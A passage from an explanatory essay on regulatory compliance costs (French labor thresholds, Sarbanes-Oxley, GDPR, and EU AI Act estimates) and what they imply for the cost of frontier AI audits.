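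Companies near the threshold might differ from others in unknown ways, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's products rose. For example, a French manufacturer that already exported cars to China gained a larger market when the Chinese bought more cars. In a sample of 20,640 exporters, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, presumably because growth would have pushed them over the threshold.

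Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. The rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 30 years, that difference would leave the economy about 3% smaller.

The drop before 50 employees is direct evidence, but the 5.7% figure depends on the model. Most of the estimated loss is at larger companies, which are assumed to innovate less because the rules take part of the gain from growing. The data show innovation rising more slowly with size above 50 employees, but that could have another cause. Aghion and colleagues checked British and American data, where no similar rules begin at 50 employees, and did not find the same change. This makes their explanation more likely, though the exact percentage is still uncertain.

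They also found that the harm was confined to incremental patents. A company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to try for something big enough to justify the cost. If this holds for AI, an audit threshold would discourage minor improvements more than major advances. That should somewhat reassure people who worry about losing breakthroughs, but it doesn't address the concern that developers will race toward more dangerous models.

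### Accounting rules and small companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a closer comparison because it makes companies pay for outside checks. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, and requires the auditors of larger listed companies to give an opinion on that assessment.

Small companies paid much more relative to their size. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that companies with a stock market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News. This ninefold difference shows the pattern from the $5 million example in real data. But the fees also cover the ordinary audit of a company's accounts, which would have been relatively expensive for small companies even without the new law.

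GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) estimated the cost of requiring an outside auditor's opinion on a company's controls by following companies that outgrew their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, since some companies pay for a trial run. The sample of 98 companies doesn't represent all listed companies, and the fee figures leave out staff time. A biotechnology company told the GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

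The first years were more expensive. One study that the GAO reviewed found that fees rose by more than 50% for companies that came under the rule between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for companies already covered. In 2007 the PCAOB removed procedures it considered unnecessary. AI audits will probably follow a similar path, because the first auditors will have to develop their methods at their clients' expense.

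Costs can also rise again without a new law. A member of one company's audit committee told the GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had grown from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, while PCAOB officials said that neither the standard nor their approach had changed. One company's experience is weak evidence, but the complaint is plausible, because auditors whose work is rechecked by inspectors have a reason to do more of it and charge the client. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that AI audits should also be rechecked, which would bring some of the same costs.

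Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, estimated the costs of regulation from companies' behavior rather than their reports. Several American disclosure and governance rules apply only when the shares held by outside investors exceed a certain value. More companies than expected sit just below these thresholds, and to stay there, some borrow money instead of issuing shares. The most a company will give up to avoid a rule indicates what the rule costs it, including indirect costs such as revealing useful information to competitors.

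Columbia Business School, where two of the economists work, puts the cost of regulation at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. For the median listed company, which is subject to more of the rules, the total is just over 4%. That burden is substantial, but it explains little of the decline in US listings that critics often blame on it. The number of listed companies has fallen from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000, and the economists attribute only 7.3% of the decline in new listings to regulatory costs. They think the growth of private funding is a more likely cause.

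This method measures only the net cost to the company and leaves out benefits to everyone else. It also needs many companies near a threshold, so it would not work for a rule that covers five AI developers.

### Start-ups and apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Critics of AI regulation often cite it as a warning, and the best-known figures on its costs come from two studies.

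#### Venture investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman used two commercial databases to compare venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for European start-ups fell 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative decline was about 31% for companies that depended heavily on data. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so part of it may have been temporary.

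MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* notes that Europe was flat between 2017 and 2018 while the United States and other places gained 50%. A flat market falls by a third relative to one that grows by 50%, even if it loses no deals. The study therefore shows harm from the GDPR only if Europe would otherwise have grown too.

A later study by some of the same economists, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), addresses part of this problem by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use little. Suppose deals in data-heavy American industries grew by 20 percentage points more than in other American industries, while the gap in Europe was only 5 points. A general American boom couldn't explain the 15-point difference, because it would have lifted both kinds of industry.

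With this method, Jin and colleagues found a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds with American investors and no European ones. This is better evidence that the GDPR discouraged some foreign investors, but it covers only one kind of deal, and European investors may have filled part of the gap. A boom limited to data-heavy American companies could still distort the result.

#### Apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, which suggests that the missing apps weren't just the worthless ones. Developers can't predict which app will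 succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts may also nearly halve the number of successes.

Economists estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps. This assumes that the GDPR caused the decline in apps on Google's store, which researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing those without a privacy policy. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect. If the law had made apps unprofitable, Apple's store, where European users spend more, should also have shrunk sharply, but it lost about a tenth of its apps over the quarters after the GDPR and nearly as many before it.

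Apple's store is an imperfect comparison, because its annual fee had already driven out many abandoned apps. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true effect may be larger. The GDPR very probably eliminated some apps, but blaming it for the loss of a third of the apps in Google's store seems unjustified, because Google was also removing apps at the time.

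### Rules that help companies

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can make companies more innovative. Economists now separate two versions of this "Porter hypothesis". The modest version predicts more innovation in whatever the rule concerns, such as cleaner engines. The ambitious version predicts that the company will be more profitable than it would have been without the rule.

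The modest claim that regulation can spur innovation has decent support. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American industries with rising pollution-control costs later spent more on research, though they did not clearly obtain more patents. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre reported in 2016 that the EU's carbon market had increased low-carbon patents by as much as 10% at the companies it covered, without reducing their other patents. Neither result establishes that the companies made more money.

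Labor rules can also change the direction of research, as the French rules did by pushing companies toward labor-saving inventions, according to Aghion and colleagues. They also mention a study that found more innovation in American states that protected employees from dismissal, perhaps because employees try harder when the company can't fire them and keep their ideas. But other economists who studied the same state laws found lower productivity and employment. A law can do both, so whether its effect appears positive or negative depends partly on what the researcher measures.

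An audit requirement could encourage developers to invent better tests, monitoring tools and ways to keep records, which other companies could then adopt. But a compliance audit alone gives developers little reason to invent them.

#### Whether buyers and investors pay for credibility

A credible audit may also help a company raise money, as the study of the PCAOB's foreign inspections suggested. Several studies that the GAO reviewed found signs that companies with lighter disclosure duties, including an exemption from getting an outside auditor's opinion on their internal controls, paid more for capital, for example by selling shares at a larger discount in their initial public offerings.

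Even a small effect of this kind can cover the cost of an audit. If a developer raises $5 billion and investors accept an annual return 0.1 percentage points lower because of the audit, the developer saves $5 million a year. However, financial audits check information that investors use to value a company. An AI safety audit mostly concerns harm to other people, which investors may not care much about unless the company would have to pay for it.

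The evidence from accounting is also mixed. Other studies found that exempt companies put the money they saved into research. Auditors also often miss problems. Among companies that later had to correct their accounts, auditors had warned of weak controls at only 34% while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Investors who know this should give the auditor's approval limited weight.

The British government expects companies to buy AI assurance, which includes audits, testing and certification, even though they have no general duty to do so. In November 2024, it estimated that 524 companies were selling these services in the UK and adding about £1 billion a year to the economy. It forecast that this contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18% a year.

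The first number is an estimate of existing business and the second is a forecast. Only 84 of the companies specialized in AI assurance. A growing market would also be weak evidence that audits benefit the economy. If a law forces a developer to buy a useless $5 million audit, the assurance market grows by $5 million and only the auditor is better off. Voluntary purchases are more informative, because the buyer must have expected to gain something.

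### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

The best-known estimate of what an AI law costs, and one of the worst, comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021). In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Mueller, who worked for an American think tank called the Center for Data Innovation, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

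The estimate relied on a study that the research institute CEPS and its partners did for the Commission. That study put compliance costs at up to 17% of spending on an AI system, and Mueller seems to have applied that figure to all AI investment in Europe. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it took to be about 10% of all AI systems. The 17% was also meant for a company that did none of the required work, whereas most companies already test whether their software is accurate.

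The first correction reduces the five-year cost estimate from €31 billion to about €3 billion. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, which would put the cost between roughly €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. The second correction would lower the cost further. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called Mueller's estimate "flawed", but the Center stood by it.

Mueller had a better point about small companies in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which put the cost for a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. Most of that is for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. CEPS had estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported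 that Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment, saying that most companies making AI systems already have such procedures.

A company that makes medical devices may already have a quality management system, but a young software company is less likely to. *The AI Act* (2022), an analysis by the consultancy Intellera, used the example of an AI company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and an AI research budget of about €3.4 million. If this company had to build a system from nothing, a cost of €400,000 would be less than 2% of its revenue but about 12% of its research budget. It would pay much less if it already had one. An average across all companies hides this difference, which matters to small companies.

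#### Costs for the largest models

Little of this applies to frontier models, which come under separate rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of those rules then under discussion, a European Parliament draft. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate was about €640,000 for extra internal tests, €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total, about €1.4 million, was 0.07% of the model's projected cost of nearly €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the share was 1.34%.

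The Future Society, which supports stricter rules, presented these estimates as rough calculations. Some of its assumptions now look too low. The free use of OpenAI's models in METR's Hugging Face investigation was worth nearly as much as The Future Society's entire allowance for outside evaluation. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be only 0.7% of the investment. The direct cost of an audit therefore seems unlikely to seriously harm innovation at companies of this size. Delays and lost staff time are more serious concerns, and these estimates don't measure how they would affect research.

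#### Newer forecasts

Industry groups still give much higher totals. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies and asked for the AI Act to be postponed, put the cost of complying with the act at €3.3 billion a year. That annual figure is higher than the corrected version of Mueller's estimate for five years. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so any figure for their annual cost must be largely a forecast. DIGITALEUROPE also estimated that cybersecurity rules cost companies €60.2 billion a year, so by its own estimates the AI Act is a small part of the regulatory burden.

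When the European Commission proposed its digital omnibus in November 2025, it expected lighter requirements for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation, to save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the whole package of digital measures would save up to €5 billion by 2029. These are the Commission's own predictions about the administrative costs of changes it wanted adopted, and they don't show that companies will spend the savings on research.

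### What nobody has measured yet

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have measured whether an AI law has reduced investment, prevented product launches or delayed them. The numbers for the AI Act are estimates of compliance costs, and those for the GDPR concern a different law.

The best-known delays in Europe don't fill this gap because they didn't involve audit requirements. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta postponed its AI assistant after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to its plans for using people's posts as training data. The American order that cut off Claude Fable 5 didn't involve an audit requirement either.

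Even once frontier audits begin, researchers will struggle to measure their effect, because the audits will cover too few companies for most statistical methods. If one of five developers slows down, the cause may be the audit, a failed training run or the departure of its best engineers.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems offer a better opportunity to study the effects of regulation. Because the rules were postponed, economists still have a year to collect data on hiring software and similar products before they apply. They could then compare these products with AI tools that aren't high-risk, in both Europe and the United States, much as Jin and colleagues did for the GDPR. They should start before the rules take effect, or they may miss part of the damage, since investment in consumer start-ups fell after the EU adopted the GDPR but before anyone had to comply.

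### From thousands of small companies to a few large ones

The GDPR is a poor guide to the cost of frontier audits because it applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app. It also reduced some companies' revenue, with 38% of the developers who relied on advertising in the German survey reporting a drop. An audit takes time and money but doesn't normally stop a developer from selling its model. A recall or an emergency order would, so the cost of those powers needs a separate estimate.

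Much of the cost of an audit is fixed, but some costs of the French rules, such as the works council's budget, grow with the payroll for as long as the company exists. A company with 49 employees can avoid these costs by not hiring another, while an AI developer that stayed small to avoid an audit would fall behind its competitors.

Frontier audits could still be harmful. Losing one of thousands of companies looking for a good app rarely matters, but with only five developers at the frontier, a rule that caused one to give up would remove a fifth of the competitors. Studies that average over thousands of small companies can't estimate that risk.

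The cost could also spread through contracts to companies that the law exempts. To answer its auditor's questions, a developer might require business customers to keep logs, describe how they use the model and report incidents. If 2,000 customers each spent $10,000 on this, the total would be $20 million, four times the price of the $5 million audit. Jia, Jin and Wagman suspected something similar after the GDPR, since many start-ups depend on large platforms' decisions about how to comply. Lawmakers could limit this cost by stating which records an audit may require from customers.

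Exempt companies could also come under the law as thresholds become easier to cross. As computing gets cheaper, developers with smaller budgets will reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. If the cost of a model at that threshold halved every two years, The Future Society's €2 billion figure would fall to about €250 million in six years. Revenue and spending thresholds exempt small developers for longer, but inflation lowers their real value. At 3% inflation, $50 million in ten years will buy what about $37 million buys today.

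Congress and the SEC have exempted more companies over time from the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement to get an outside auditor's opinion on their financial controls. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies. In 2012, it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years and required the revenue limit for that exemption to be adjusted for inflation every five years. In 2020, the SEC also exempted companies with low revenue but valuable shares, such as biotechnology firms still developing their first drug. The revenue tests in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect for AI developers with few sales.
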